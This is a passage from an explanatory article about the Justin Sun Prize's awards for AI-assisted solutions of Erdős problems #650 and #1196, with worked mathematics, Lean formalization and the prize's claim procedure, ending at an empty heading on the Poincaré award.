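# The Justin Sun Prize's November 2026 awards for work on two Erdős problems, and the part AI played

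## What are the Justin Sun Prize, the Erdős problems and Lean?

On 16 November 2026 the office of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun announced new recipients of the Justin Sun Prize, a cash award for solving mathematical problems. Its announcement, *Justin Sun Prize Recognizes New Work on Two Erdos Problems* (2026), concerned two of the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the full title also stressed the role of artificial intelligence in mathematics. The office published it through Newsfile, a paid service for distributing press releases, so it is the prize's own account of itself.

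Sun comes from Xining in western China and studied history at Peking University. He is best known for founding TRON, a blockchain, which is a record of transactions kept by many computers together rather than by a single bank. He also owns the cryptocurrency exchanges Poloniex and HTX, and from 2021 to 2023 he represented Grenada at the World Trade Organization.

The prize began in September 2026. Sun promoted it as a Nobel Prize for the age of AI that would make up for the lack of a Nobel in mathematics, according to 肖 (2026), *孙宇晨推出AI诺奖，头像名称全是自己，但第一名没来领671万*, on the Chinese news site ifeng. The organizers published a list of eligible problems, initially 1,022, and attached rewards to their solutions. There is no yearly round, and the prize takes no nominations. A proof qualifies only after a computer has checked it in a language called Lean. The prize pays in stablecoins, digital tokens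 meant to hold the value of a dollar, and only after the people responsible for the proof claim the money. The first batch of 66 results already had complete Lean proofs.

### Erdős, his rewards and the catalog

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than a thousand papers. For years he had no fixed home and traveled with a suitcase from one mathematician's house to the next, posing problems in print and in letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he posed thousands. Most belong to number theory (the study of whole numbers), combinatorics (the study of how finite collections can be counted and arranged) or graph theory (the study of networks of points joined by lines). Many can be stated in a sentence or two.

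Erdős often offered cash prizes, paid out of his own pocket, to the first person to solve a problem. They could range from a token $10 or $25 for an ordinary problem to thousands of dollars for one he thought difficult or important. The money was mostly unimportant to the winners. Endre Szemerédi, who solved a famous Erdős problem about evenly spaced numbers, later won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honors in mathematics. According to Nautilus' *Cash for Math*, he received that award mainly for work that grew out of his solution. Erdős valued problems that had resisted good mathematicians for decades. When a problem does so, he wrote in a passage reproduced on the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, "it may indicate that new ideas will be needed".

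Erdős's offers remained open after his death. His remaining funds helped pay $10,000 to five mathematicians, including James Maynard and Terence Tao, for proofs about the gaps between consecutive prime numbers. His friend Ronald Graham put up half of the sum, according to Nautilus. The Combinatorics Foundation, a nonprofit, still honors the rewards "within reason", according to its *Erdős Problems*. One condition is that Erdős made the offer in one of his own publications, so a rumor or someone's memory of a lecture does not count.

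For a long time nobody had a full list of Erdős's problems. In 1998 Graham and Fan Chung published a book with about 200 of the problems in graph theory, but the ones in number theory remained scattered through decades of papers. Early in 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to gather them, at first for his own use. He put a couple of hundred on a website and kept adding more. Where Erdős had phrased a question loosely, Bloom worked out the most sensible version.

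Each problem in Bloom's catalog has a number and a page with its statement, the known results, references, and a status label such as "open" or "proved". In *Erdős Problem #143*, for instance, Bloom credits three mathematicians with a partial solution, and the page also records that a version of the statement exists in Lean. Visitors can mark a problem as difficult or say that they are working on it. Bloom also counts problems that Erdős posed with others.

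The catalog's database listed 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. Of these, 576 had been resolved and 645 had not.

The catalog labels a problem "open" when its contributors know of no solution, but one may already exist. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of these had been solved years earlier and someone had only just rediscovered or verified the proof. Problem 333 was still listed as open in December 2025, when a user of the site noticed that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977.

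A place in the catalog also doesn't imply that a problem is hard or important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* compares the Erdős problems with the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of questions that mathematicians chose for their significance. Many of Erdős's questions never attracted much attention, although the name "Erdős problem" suggests a similar standard. Some have defeated specialists for half a century, while others probably needed only someone to spend a few days on them. Readers therefore learn little from the news that someone has solved an Erdős problem unless they know which one.

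### One problem in full

Problem 242, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, needs nothing beyond school fractions. A unit fraction is a fraction with 1 on top, such as 1/2 or 1/30. The conjecture, in the form that ACW (2012), in *Erdős–Straus conjecture*, gives it, is that for every whole number n greater than 2 there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

The catalog's wording also asks for x, y and z to be different from one another.

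Take n = 17. One natural way to break up 4/17 is to be greedy: subtract the largest unit fraction that fits, then do the same with whatever remains. The largest that fits into 4/17 is 1/5, which leaves 3/85. The largest that fits into 3/85 is 1/29, which leaves 2/2465. Continuing in this way gives

4/17 = 1/5 + 1/29 + 1/1233 + 1/3039345,

which is one fraction too many. A less greedy second choice does better:

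4/17 = 1/5 + 1/30 + 1/510.

The conjecture is that some such choice exists for every n. Computer searches have confirmed it up to very large values of n, and mathematicians have shown that exceptions, if there are any, must be rare. MathWorld's *Erdős-Straus Conjecture*, which cites the catalog's entry as of 1 October 2026, says there are at most N·exp(−c(ln N)^(3/4)) exceptions up to N, where c is a positive constant. The factor that multiplies N shrinks toward zero as N grows, so the share of numbers up to N that are exceptions does too. This doesn't settle the conjecture, because the bound still allows some exceptions.

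### What a proof is, and what Lean does with one

A proof covers every value of n, while a search can cover only finitely many. It is a chain of statements, ending with the theorem, in which each statement follows logically from definitions, agreed starting assumptions or earlier statements.

The proof that the greedy method never needs more than four fractions is a short, easy example. Let a/n be the fraction still to be broken up, and let 1/m be the largest unit fraction that fits into it.

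1. Subtracting 1/m from a/n leaves (am − n)/(nm).
2. Since 1/m was the largest that fits, 1/(m − 1) was too large, which means that a(m − 1) is less than n.
3. Rearranging that inequality shows that am − n is less than a. So the new numerator is smaller than the old one.
4. The numerator starts at 4 and falls at every step, so it reaches zero after four steps at the most.

In the example of 4/17 the numerators ran 4, 3, 2, 1.

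This argument is correct, and most readers would accept it, but it has a small gap when n is 3. The first fraction to subtract is then 1/1, so m is 1, and step 2 uses 1/0, which does not exist. The repair is trivial, since 4/3 is 1 + 1/3, and a mathematician writing for colleagues might well leave it out. Published proofs are full of such omissions, and nearly all of them are harmless, though occasionally one hides a real mistake.

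Lean does not allow such omissions. It is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, together with a program that checks every step. 肖 compares it to an unusually strict mathematics teacher who wants to see which assumptions a step uses, which theorem it relies on and how the next line follows. Authors can draw on mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already written in Lean, but they would still need a separate line for the case n = 3.

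Rewriting a statement or a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it, is called formalization. A statement alone can be very short. The following one is a sample from Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems in Lean that also includes many Erdős problems:

```
theorem foo : Transcendental ℚ (rexp 1 + π) := by
  sorry
```

This code states a theorem named "foo", which says that e + π is transcendental over the rational numbers, and leaves out the proof. The word "foo" is a programmer's dummy name, and the claim follows the colon. The symbol ℚ stands for the rational numbers, or ordinary fractions, and "rexp 1" is the exponential function at 1, which is the constant e, about 2.718. A number is transcendental if it solves no polynomial equation with rational coefficients (apart from the empty equation 0 = 0). The square root of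 2 is not transcendental, because it solves x² = 2. The symbols ":= by" mark the start of the proof, and "sorry" stands where the proof should be. Lean accepts this placeholder but issues a warning, so that the result isn't mistaken for a finished theorem. Google DeepMind tags this statement as an open research problem.

With a proof in place of "sorry", the warning goes away. The fractions for n = 17 need only one line:

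```
example : (4 : ℚ) / 17 = 1/5 + 1/30 + 1/510 := by norm_num
```

The command "norm_num" makes Lean work out the arithmetic and build a proof of the answer, which the checker then verifies. If you change 510 to 511, Lean reports an error. A proof of the whole Erdős–Straus conjecture would have the same form, a statement followed by its proof. The statement would begin "for every n greater than 2", and the proof might run to thousands of lines.

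### Solving and formalizing

Solving a problem means finding an argument that settles it, and formalizing the solution means writing out that argument in enough detail that Lean accepts it. These tasks require different skills, and different people often do them, sometimes years apart. A solution can be valid without a Lean version. Google DeepMind's collection counts a problem as solved when experts widely accept a solution, whether or not a formal proof exists. Its sample entry for Fermat's Last Theorem is tagged "solved" but has "sorry" in place of the proof, because the collection leaves out long proofs.

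Formalizing the statement is a separate and much smaller job. The "formalised statement" field on Bloom's pages refers to this. It can be filled in while the problem is still open, and Willems warns readers not to confuse it with a checked solution.

Willems's figures for 17 October 2026 show how many of the resolved Erdős problems had not yet been formalized. The last row and the 68 in the row above it are calculated from the other figures.

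| Outcome | Problems | Solution in Lean | No solution in Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proved | 336 | 183 | 153 |
| Disproved | 139 | 97 | 42 |
| Settled in another way | 101 | 33 | 68 |
| All resolved | 576 | 313 | 263 |

A little over half of the resolved problems had a solution in Lean. The share was higher for disproofs (70%) than for proofs (54%), perhaps because a single counterexample is often easier to write out in full than an argument that covers every case.

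AI has made the second job more pressing. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read, in which an AI system found the proof, checked it and wrote it up. Lean can check the logic of such a proof without a human reader, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. The Justin Sun Prize requires a complete Lean proof before it pays, and sets aside part of each reward for whoever wrote that proof.

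## How did people and AI solve problems #650 and #1196?

In October 2026, the Office of Justin Sun named Wouter van Doorn, Quanyu Tang and Yanyang Li as recipients for contributions to six Erdős problems: #369, #457, #469, #650, #1044 and #1196. Van Doorn works for a company that handles customer service for other firms, according to Quanta Magazine, and about ten years ago he almost completed a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium. Tang is at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Li is at Southeast University in Nanjing.

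Four of the six problems have short statements. Problem #369 is whether, for any fixed k and all large enough n, the numbers up to n include k in a row with no large prime factors. Problem #457 is whether, for infinitely many n, every prime up to slightly more than 2 log n divides the product of the roughly log n numbers after n. Problem #469 concerns numbers that are the sum of some of their smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, but have no smaller divisor with that property. The question is whether their reciprocals have a finite sum. Problem #1044 concerns polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in the unit disk. The points where such a polynomial has absolute value below 1 form one or more regions, and the task is to find how short the longest boundary of any region can be.

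The researchers have published papers on #650 and #1196 that describe what AI contributed at each stage. Much of the work took place in public on Bloom's site.

### Matching numbers to multiples

The task in #650 is to assign each number in a set one of its multiples inside an interval, without using any multiple twice. For 2, 3 and 4, this is always possible in any interval of length 8, twice the largest number, excluding the endpoints. Such an interval contains at least seven consecutive whole numbers, so it has at least one multiple of 4, two multiples of 3 and three multiples of 2. If you assign multiples to 4, 3 and 2 in that order, there is always a free one left for each number.

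With larger sets this can fail, because several numbers may have the same few multiples in the interval. The problem is to find how many matches are guaranteed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), by van Doorn, Li and Tang, defines f(m) as the largest number r with the following property. For every set A of m positive whole numbers, with largest member M, and every real number x, one can pair r different members of A with r different whole numbers strictly between x and x + 2M, so that each of those members divides the number paired with it.

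The question becomes interesting at length 2M, because for an interval longer than M but shorter than 2M, there are sets of every size that allow only one match. The new proof works for every length from 2M up to, but not including, 3M. For intervals of length 3M or more, Erdős wrote, "all hell breaks loose", and it is still unclear what to expect.

In 1959 Erdős and Surányi proved that f(m) is at least √m. Erdős and Selfridge later found an upper bound of 2⌈√m⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a set of 100 numbers, this left anything from 10 to 20 possible. Van Doorn and colleagues proved that

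f(m) = min(m, ⌈2√m⌉).

So the answer for 100 numbers is exactly 20. For sets of up to five numbers, the formula gives m itself, so every number gets a match. This can first fail with six numbers, since 2√6 is about 4.9 and f(6) is therefore 5.

One such failure that can be checked by hand uses the set {16, 17, 18, 19, 22, 23} and the number N = 2,756,160. The interval from N − 15 to N + 31 has length 46, twice the largest member of the set. N is 1,584 × 1,740, so it is a multiple of 16, 18 and 22, which all divide 1,584. N − 1 is 17 × 19 × 23 × 371, so it is a multiple of the other three. Each of the six numbers has exactly two multiples in the interval. In the grid below, each number is in the row of its lower multiple and the column of its higher one.

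| Lower multiple | N + 16 | N + 18 | N + 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 16 | 18 | 22 |
| N − 1 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

For example, 17 divides both N − 1 and N + 16. Its next multiples in either direction, N − 18 and N + 33, fall outside the interval. The six numbers have only five multiples between them in the interval, so at least one number can't be matched with its own multiple. Five matches are possible: 16 with N, 17 with N + 16, 18 with N + 18, 22 with N + 22, and 19 with N − 1.

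### Why the square root appears

The proof is also based on the grid. A grid with s rows and t columns has room for st numbers but uses only s + t multiples. For a given number of cells, the grid closest to a square uses the fewest multiples, just as a square has the shortest perimeter of any rectangle with the same area. A 10-by-10 grid holds 100 numbers on 20 multiples. Van Doorn and colleagues construct a set and an interval with this pattern for every s and t. The numbers in their construction are generally enormous because it starts from the least common multiple of all the numbers from 1 to st.

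That gives the upper bound. For the lower bound one has to show that no set can do worse than a square grid:

1. Cut the interval in the middle, into two halves of length M.
2. Every number a in the set is at most M, so it has a multiple in the lower half. Call the largest such multiple u. The next multiple, u + a, then lies in the upper half.
3. Put a in the cell with row u and column u + a. The difference between the two is a, so two different numbers never land in the same cell.
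4. If a group of k numbers uses p rows and q columns, then k is at most pq. Since p + q is always at least 2√(pq), the group has at least 2√k multiples between them.

The argument ends with a generalization of Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result about pairing the members of two sets. It implies that the best possible matching leaves out only as many numbers as the largest shortfall, meaning the most by which any group's size exceeds its number of multiples. By step 4, a group of k numbers has a shortfall of at most k − 2√k. This bound is largest when the group is the whole set of m numbers, so at least 2√m numbers get a match, or all of them if m is smaller than 2√m.

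The AI-generated draft went wrong on an exception to Step 2. If x is a multiple of M, the largest multiple of M in the lower half is the midpoint, x + M, and the next is the endpoint, x + 2M, which is outside the interval. The remedy is to match M with the midpoint, set both aside, and find other cells for the numbers that would have used the midpoint.

Replacing a cell with the nearest multiples on either side of the midpoint can give two numbers the same cell. Suppose M is 7 and the interval runs from 14 to 28, with midpoint 21. The number 3 divides 21, so it needs a new cell, and its nearest multiples on either side are 18 and 24. But if 6 is also in the set, it already has the cell (18, 24). In the published proof, the researchers avoid this clash by giving 3 the next multiples out, 15 and 27. They do the same for any number that divides the midpoint but whose double does not, as long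 as the double is smaller than M. They then check case by case that no two numbers share a cell.

### How a formal proof repaired the draft

GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available through OpenAI's ChatGPT, wrote the first draft. The draft contained the main strategy, but its rule for the exceptional case could put two numbers in the same cell, so the counting in step 4 failed in that case. Nobody had noticed this error when the researchers gave the draft to Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle returned a complete formal proof in a 1,116-line file with 42 lemmas.

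The researchers found the gap only afterwards, when they looked more closely at the draft. They describe this as worrying and also confusing, since Lean had already accepted the proof. To find out why, they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and saw that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that works. They used that rule in the paper.

This episode is good evidence for using formalization, but it also shows a limit. Lean accepted a proof of the right theorem, but the check did not reveal that this proof differed from the draft. If the researchers had relied on the Lean file and published the draft, the theorem would have been correct but the published argument for it would have been wrong. They avoided this by reading both versions.

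Van Doorn and colleagues state that the exposition and final proofs are entirely human-written. The original proofs were too long, and rewriting them by hand cut the length by about half. They suggest using the same sequence more generally: a language model searches for a proof, a formal system makes it rigorous, and people rely less on checking every line themselves.

Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that "a lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI," because the ideas were not his own. He describes his part as understanding an idea from a language model, then simplifying and generalizing it, and he considers the resulting proofs simpler and easier to read than ChatGPT's. The record of #650 supports this account, although the paper credits Aristotle rather than a person with the repair.

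### Weighing primitive sets

Problem #1196 goes back to 1966, when Erdős, András Sárközy and Szemerédi asked how large a primitive set can be if all its members are large. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes or {2, 5, 9, 21}. Because many primitive sets are infinite, Erdős measured their size by giving each number *a* the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), where log is the natural logarithm, and adding up the weights.

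The weights for {2, 5, 9, 21} are about 0.721, 0.124, 0.051 and 0.016, which add up to 0.912. Smaller numbers have much larger weights, so a few of them can outweigh many larger ones. The hundred numbers from 101 to 200 also form a primitive set, because doubling any of them gives more than 200, but their weights add up to only about 0.14.

The sum of the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows without limit, but Erdős proved in 1935 that with the logarithm in the weight, the total stays below a fixed bound for every primitive set. He later conjectured that the primes have the highest total of any primitive set, about 1.6366. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved this in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (2022), which grew out of his doctoral work. He had also worked on #1196 and got stuck.

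The conjecture in #1196 is that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, then the total is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. The error may depend on x but not on the set. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, a formal version of the statement in Lean, makes this explicit by asking for one error function that works for all primitive sets. Lichtman's methods had brought the limiting bound down to about 1.399. The solution brings it down to 1, and Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, give the error a definite size:

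the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

The notation O(1/log x) stands for an error no larger than some constant times 1/log x. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, used GPT to find that the constant can be reduced to about 0.577, apart from smaller terms. For x equal to one million, this gives an error of about 0.04. The error shrinks slowly as x grows, but the 1 in the bound cannot be lowered, because the set of all numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repetitions, has a total that approaches 1 as k grows. The smallest member of this set is 2^k, so all its members are large when k is large.

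### A random walk through the divisors

The key idea is a random walk that starts at a number and moves to a smaller divisor at each step until it reaches 1. From 12, it might go to 6, then 2, then 1. Each number on the path divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number on any path. The probabilities that the walk passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.

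The hard part is choosing the right probabilities. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof used the von Mangoldt function Λ(q), a standard tool in the study of primes. It equals log p when q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. Adding Λ(q) over all the divisors q of n gives log n. The values Λ(q)/log n therefore add up to 1, so each can serve as the probability of dividing n by q. For n = 12, the probabilities are as follows:

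| Divide 12 by | Result | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |

The walk from 12 passes through 4 with probability 0.44 and through 3, either directly or by way of 6, with probability 0.39. It therefore hits the primitive set {3, 4} with probability 0.83. Otherwise it goes from 12 to 6 to 2 and misses both.

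A walk from 12 only concerns the divisors of 12. To cover all large numbers at once, the proof starts walks from many numbers, each with its own amount of probability, or "mass". (The total mass need not be 1.) The aim is that a mass of exactly 1/(n log n), the weight of n, passes through every n from x up to some huge limit. The argument in Alexeev and colleagues then runs like this:

1. Mass arrives at n from its multiples. If a multiple nq carries its intended mass, 1/(nq log(nq)), it passes the fraction Λ(q)/log(nq) of this on to n.
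2. Added over all q, these contributions never come to more than 1/(n log n). Starting some new mass at n makes up the difference.
3. No mass disappears on the way, so the total that the proof puts in equals the total that eventually drops below x. Each n below x receives about 1/(n log x) directly from numbers above x. The sum of 1/n up to x is about log x, so the two logarithms cancel and the total is about 1.
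4. A primitive set meets each walk at most once. So the mass passing through its members, which is the sum of their weights, is also at most about 1.

Written out, the argument takes little more than a page, plus some standard estimates about primes. Earlier work had in effect used a simpler walk that always divides by the largest prime factor, going from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. With that walk, the basic argument gives a bound of about 1.78 instead of 1. The bound is weaker because always removing the largest prime tends to select numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, as Tao (2026) explains in a blog post also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. The von Mangoldt walk favors large primes but may divide by others, which removes this bias.

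Lichtman had improved on the simple walk by also accounting for the second-largest prime factor. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he recalls that he had long planned to continue to the third, the fourth and so on. Each further prime added a dimension to an integral that he would have had to optimize, and the calculation became very complicated. The new argument avoids that integral by treating all the prime factors together.

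### From one prompt to eight authors

Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, put this problem to ChatGPT in April 2026. The catalog entry credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the solution, "prompted by Price". Price told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that he didn't know what the problem was and was just trying out Erdős problems, as he sometimes did.

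Price prompted the model on 13 April, according to the blog *21st Century Mathematics* (2026). In the prompt, which a commenter copied into pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, he told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of whether it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. He did not mention that the problem was open. He and his friend Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, had found that an earlier model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. The model returned a proof after 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

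Price says that he cannot verify such proofs himself. He sent this one to Barreto, who saw that it might be special and alerted specialists. Castelvecchi reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that Barreto also had the proof formalized with software from Math, Inc. So for #1196, as for #650, an AI system wrote the Lean proof. Within two days of the prompt, the proof had been checked in Lean and Terence Tao had found a different, simpler one.

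Lichtman called the AI's original text "actually quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to understand the argument. He and Tao then shortened the argument. In the catalog discussion, Tao remarked that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to dwell on routine steps and pass quickly over the most original ones. This makes a proof harder to learn from, even when Lean has confirmed it.

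The paper appeared in early May, with Boris Alexeev, Barreto, Li, Lichtman, Price, Jibran Iqbal Shah, Tang and Tao as its authors. Alexeev works at OpenAI, which makes the model. The paper uses the same method for several related questions:

- Problem #1217, also from 1966, is about sets that contain a sizable share of the whole numbers, in a particular logarithmic sense. The authors show that such a set contains an infinite sequence in which each number divides the next, and that this sequence is as dense as one could expect.
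- For Lichtman's theorem about the primes, problem #164 in the catalog, they give a shorter proof.
- They also show that no primitive set of even numbers has a higher total than the set containing only the number 2. Lichtman had proved the corresponding statement for every odd prime and left this case open.

AI's contribution to these results varied. GPT-5.4 Pro also produced a proof for #1217 in an autonomous run similar to Price's. In the new proof for #164, people supplied the random walk and suggested two inequalities, and the model helped with the rest. The model also helped with the result on even numbers. Alexeev and colleagues state that they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, starting from the AI-generated versions where useful.

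Przemek Chojecki, who was not part of this group, has since used GPT-5.4 to adapt the method to #858, a question about sets that satisfy a weaker condition than primitivity. A single prompt was not enough for that problem. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, the solution's author describes a "messy result of back-and-forth" with several copies of the model.

### Whether the model was lucky

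One success from one prompt could be a fluke, especially when people are trying the same models on hundreds of problems and mostly report what works. Tao raised this possibility in the catalog discussion. He noticed that the most obvious variants of the von Mangoldt walk do not immediately solve the problem, and at first called the AI "lucky" to have found one that does. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning. In it, the model considers random walks early on, gives them up, looks for counterexamples and then returns to random walks. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, so it doesn't show how the model found the most important step of the proof.

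Arb Research, a research firm, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and told it not to search the internet. After a quick reading, Tao counted eight runs that produced a claimed proof, and another participant identified the two that did not. Most runs took 37 to 68 minutes, but one of the failures stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a technical fault. Almost all the runs used a random chain of divisors. None highlighted the von Mangoldt walk, and several reached a slightly sharper inequality by another method.

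The particular walk in Price's proof may have been a lucky find, but the solution as a whole probably was not, because the model could apparently reach it in several ways. However, the count of eight covers runs that ended with a claimed proof, and a quick reading is weaker evidence than a Lean check of each proof.

The repeated success also suggests that the problem was easier than its history implied. Tao told Scientific American that the people who worked on it had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". His explanation in the discussion is that earlier proofs mainly used a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones use all of its prime factors. The new proofs were the first to apply two older tools together to this problem. One was random chains, which combinatorialists had long used to bound families of sets in which no set contains another, and the other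 was the von Mangoldt function, which dates from the nineteenth century.

Opinions differ on how important that is. Lichtman said the method confirmed his intuition, held since graduate school, that these problems belong together. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a critic of the hype about AI in mathematics, was more reserved. He told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions of Erdős problems. The number of further theorems in the paper supports Lichtman's view, at least within the study of primitive sets.

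### Who supplied the idea, the check and the exposition

| Contribution | #650 | #1196 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | GPT-5.4 Pro, in a draft with a gap | GPT-5.4 Pro, in a full proof from one prompt |
| Repair | Aristotle | None needed for the result, though the text was hard to follow |
| Check in Lean | Aristotle | Math, Inc.'s software, at Barreto's initiative |
| Exposition | Van Doorn, Li and Tang | The eight authors, building on simplifications by Tao and Lichtman |

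In both cases the central idea came from a general-purpose language model, and a more specialized AI system turned it into Lean. People chose the problem, decided the output was worth pursuing, and wrote the version other mathematicians can read. For #650, writing that version mostly meant simplifying a finished argument. For #1196, the authors also did new mathematics, working out why the method succeeds and where else it applies.

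Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, by which he means explaining it and relating it to what mathematicians already know. For #1196, generation took 80 minutes and verification at most two days. Digestion took longer. Three weeks after the prompt, the authors still described their paper as a work in progress, and only two of its six main theorems had Lean proofs.

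The three recipients listed in October were Li, Tang and van Doorn. Li and Tang are authors of both papers, while van Doorn is an author only of the one on #650. Price, whose prompt produced the proof of #1196, is not on the list.

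## How does a proof win the prize, and who has been paid?

The Justin Sun Prize pays only after it has accepted a claim, so it can announce a winning result long before it pays anyone. An announced result may be only "named", meaning that the prize has listed it as eligible or "awarded", whether or not anyone has claimed the money. An award is confirmed once the recipient has claimed it and the prize has accepted that person's identity and contribution.

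### From the prize list to the payment

The fullest accounts of the procedure are by 肖 and in 中金在线's *黎曼猜想 Lean 证明通过多方独立核验，孙宇晨奖 100 万美元奖励开放申领* (2026), an article that this Chinese financial site took from the portal Sohu. It reads much like the prize's own publicity. Together they give the following steps:

1. The organizers put a problem on the prize list. The reward for the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, has the number JSP-000001.
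2. Someone finds a proof, which may be older than the prize.
3. The same person or someone else formalizes it in Lean.
4. A contributor claims the reward, following instructions in the prize's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
5. The prize reviews who did what, who did it first, who the claimant is and whether that person is eligible. It then gives public notice of the award, and the recipient formally accepts it.
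6. The prize pays in stablecoins. The recipient can choose USDT on Sun's TRON or USDC on Ethereum, a competing blockchain. The blockchain keeps a record of the transfer.

The prize has five tiers. A result in the top tier earns $1 million. For the other four, a committee sets the amount according to how important it considers the result, so someone who starts work on a lower-tier problem can't know what a solution will pay. Erdős, by contrast, named his sums in advance.

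The solver gets 70% of the reward the committee sets for a result, and the formalizer gets 30%. A team that did both jobs can take the whole amount.

This division works well for a theorem that one person proved and another later formalized, but it fits #650 and #1196 poorly because AI systems did most of both jobs. To pay for such work, the prize has to credit the models' work to a person or company. For #1196, Price is arguably the solver because of his prompt, and Barreto is arguably the formalizer, but the October list names neither. 肖 mentions no share for simplifying and explaining a proof.

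Under the prize's rules, problems also never leave the list, even after someone solves them, so the list's length is not a count of open questions. Awards are never returned, which makes the review in step 5 more important, because the prize can't expect to get its money back if a mistake comes to light later. One possible mistake is to reward a solution that is not new, which could easily have happened with a case like Problem 333.

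### The record so far

| Date in 2026 | What the prize announced | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 September | 66 results, including one by OpenAI with a $1 million reward | Named results |
| 5 October | Its "first confirmed awards" | Confirmed, according to the prize |
| 26 October | A pilot with the mathematics platform MathDB, covering 50 problems | A program, not an award |
| 16 November | Recipients for work on two Erdős problems | Recipients named |
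| By 24 November | The $1 million reward for the Riemann hypothesis | Open for claims |
| 25 November | An award for formalizing the Poincaré conjecture | Confirmed, according to the prize |

The 66 results named in September were about 6% of the problems then on the prize list. The total Sun would pay if everyone claimed can't be calculated, because the committee sets the amounts below the top tier.

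OpenAI's result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. As of 24 September, OpenAI had not claimed the $1 million or responded, 肖 reported.

OpenAI may never claim Sun's prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for each of those. When OpenAI announced its solution in September, it said it did not plan to take the Clay money, according to *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This was not a refusal of Sun's prize, but OpenAI has little obvious reason to go through an identity check for $1 million from a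 new prize if it is passing up the same sum from the best-known prize for these problems.

### Is the Riemann reward $1 million or $300,000?

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Within four days of the release, after several independent checks, the Justin Sun Prize opened the $1 million reward to claims.

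中金在线 then reports that Alpöge's team can expect $300,000, which is only the formalizer's 30% share of the $1 million. The team also found the proof, so under the rule 肖 describes, it should be able to claim the other $700,000.

The article doesn't explain the lower figure. The prize's organizers can hardly doubt that the problem is solved if they accept the formalization, because a complete Lean proof of the right statement is a solution. They may still be undecided about who deserves credit for finding the proof. The reviews of attribution and priority were still to come, and Alpöge has given Claude a great deal of credit.

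The figure may also be a mistake. The article states the 30% rule and then says that this "means" the team may receive $300,000. Someone seems to have deduced the number from the rule, and may have overlooked that the solvers and the formalizers were the same people. *數學難題黎曼猜想證明獲核驗 「孫宇晨獎」開放100萬美元獎勵申領* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條, repeats the deduction three days later in nearly the same words. That suggests a common source, so it isn't independent confirmation. On the evidence available, $300,000 is better read as a minimum for a successful claim than as the prize's decision about the whole reward.

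The prize had earlier said it intended to give $1 million each to two results related to the Riemann hypothesis, subject to final checks. The reward it opened in November, JSP-000001, is one of these two, and 中金在线 does not identify the other.

The article says that opening a reward for claims is not the same as awarding or paying it. It reports no claim by Alpöge or Anthropic.

The Clay Mathematics Institute also offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis and has moved more slowly. On 6 December, IT之家 reported that the institute's head, Martin Bridson, said it was still discussing who should get the credit. Alpöge had not said whether he would claim that money either. Bridson also said that Clay would not pay until mathematicians had extracted enough human-understandable knowledge from the proof. The Justin Sun Prize's reported rules include no such condition, which helps explain how it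 could open claims within days. Both institutions still have to decide how to credit a proof that a person and a model found together.

### The award for the Poincaré conjecture

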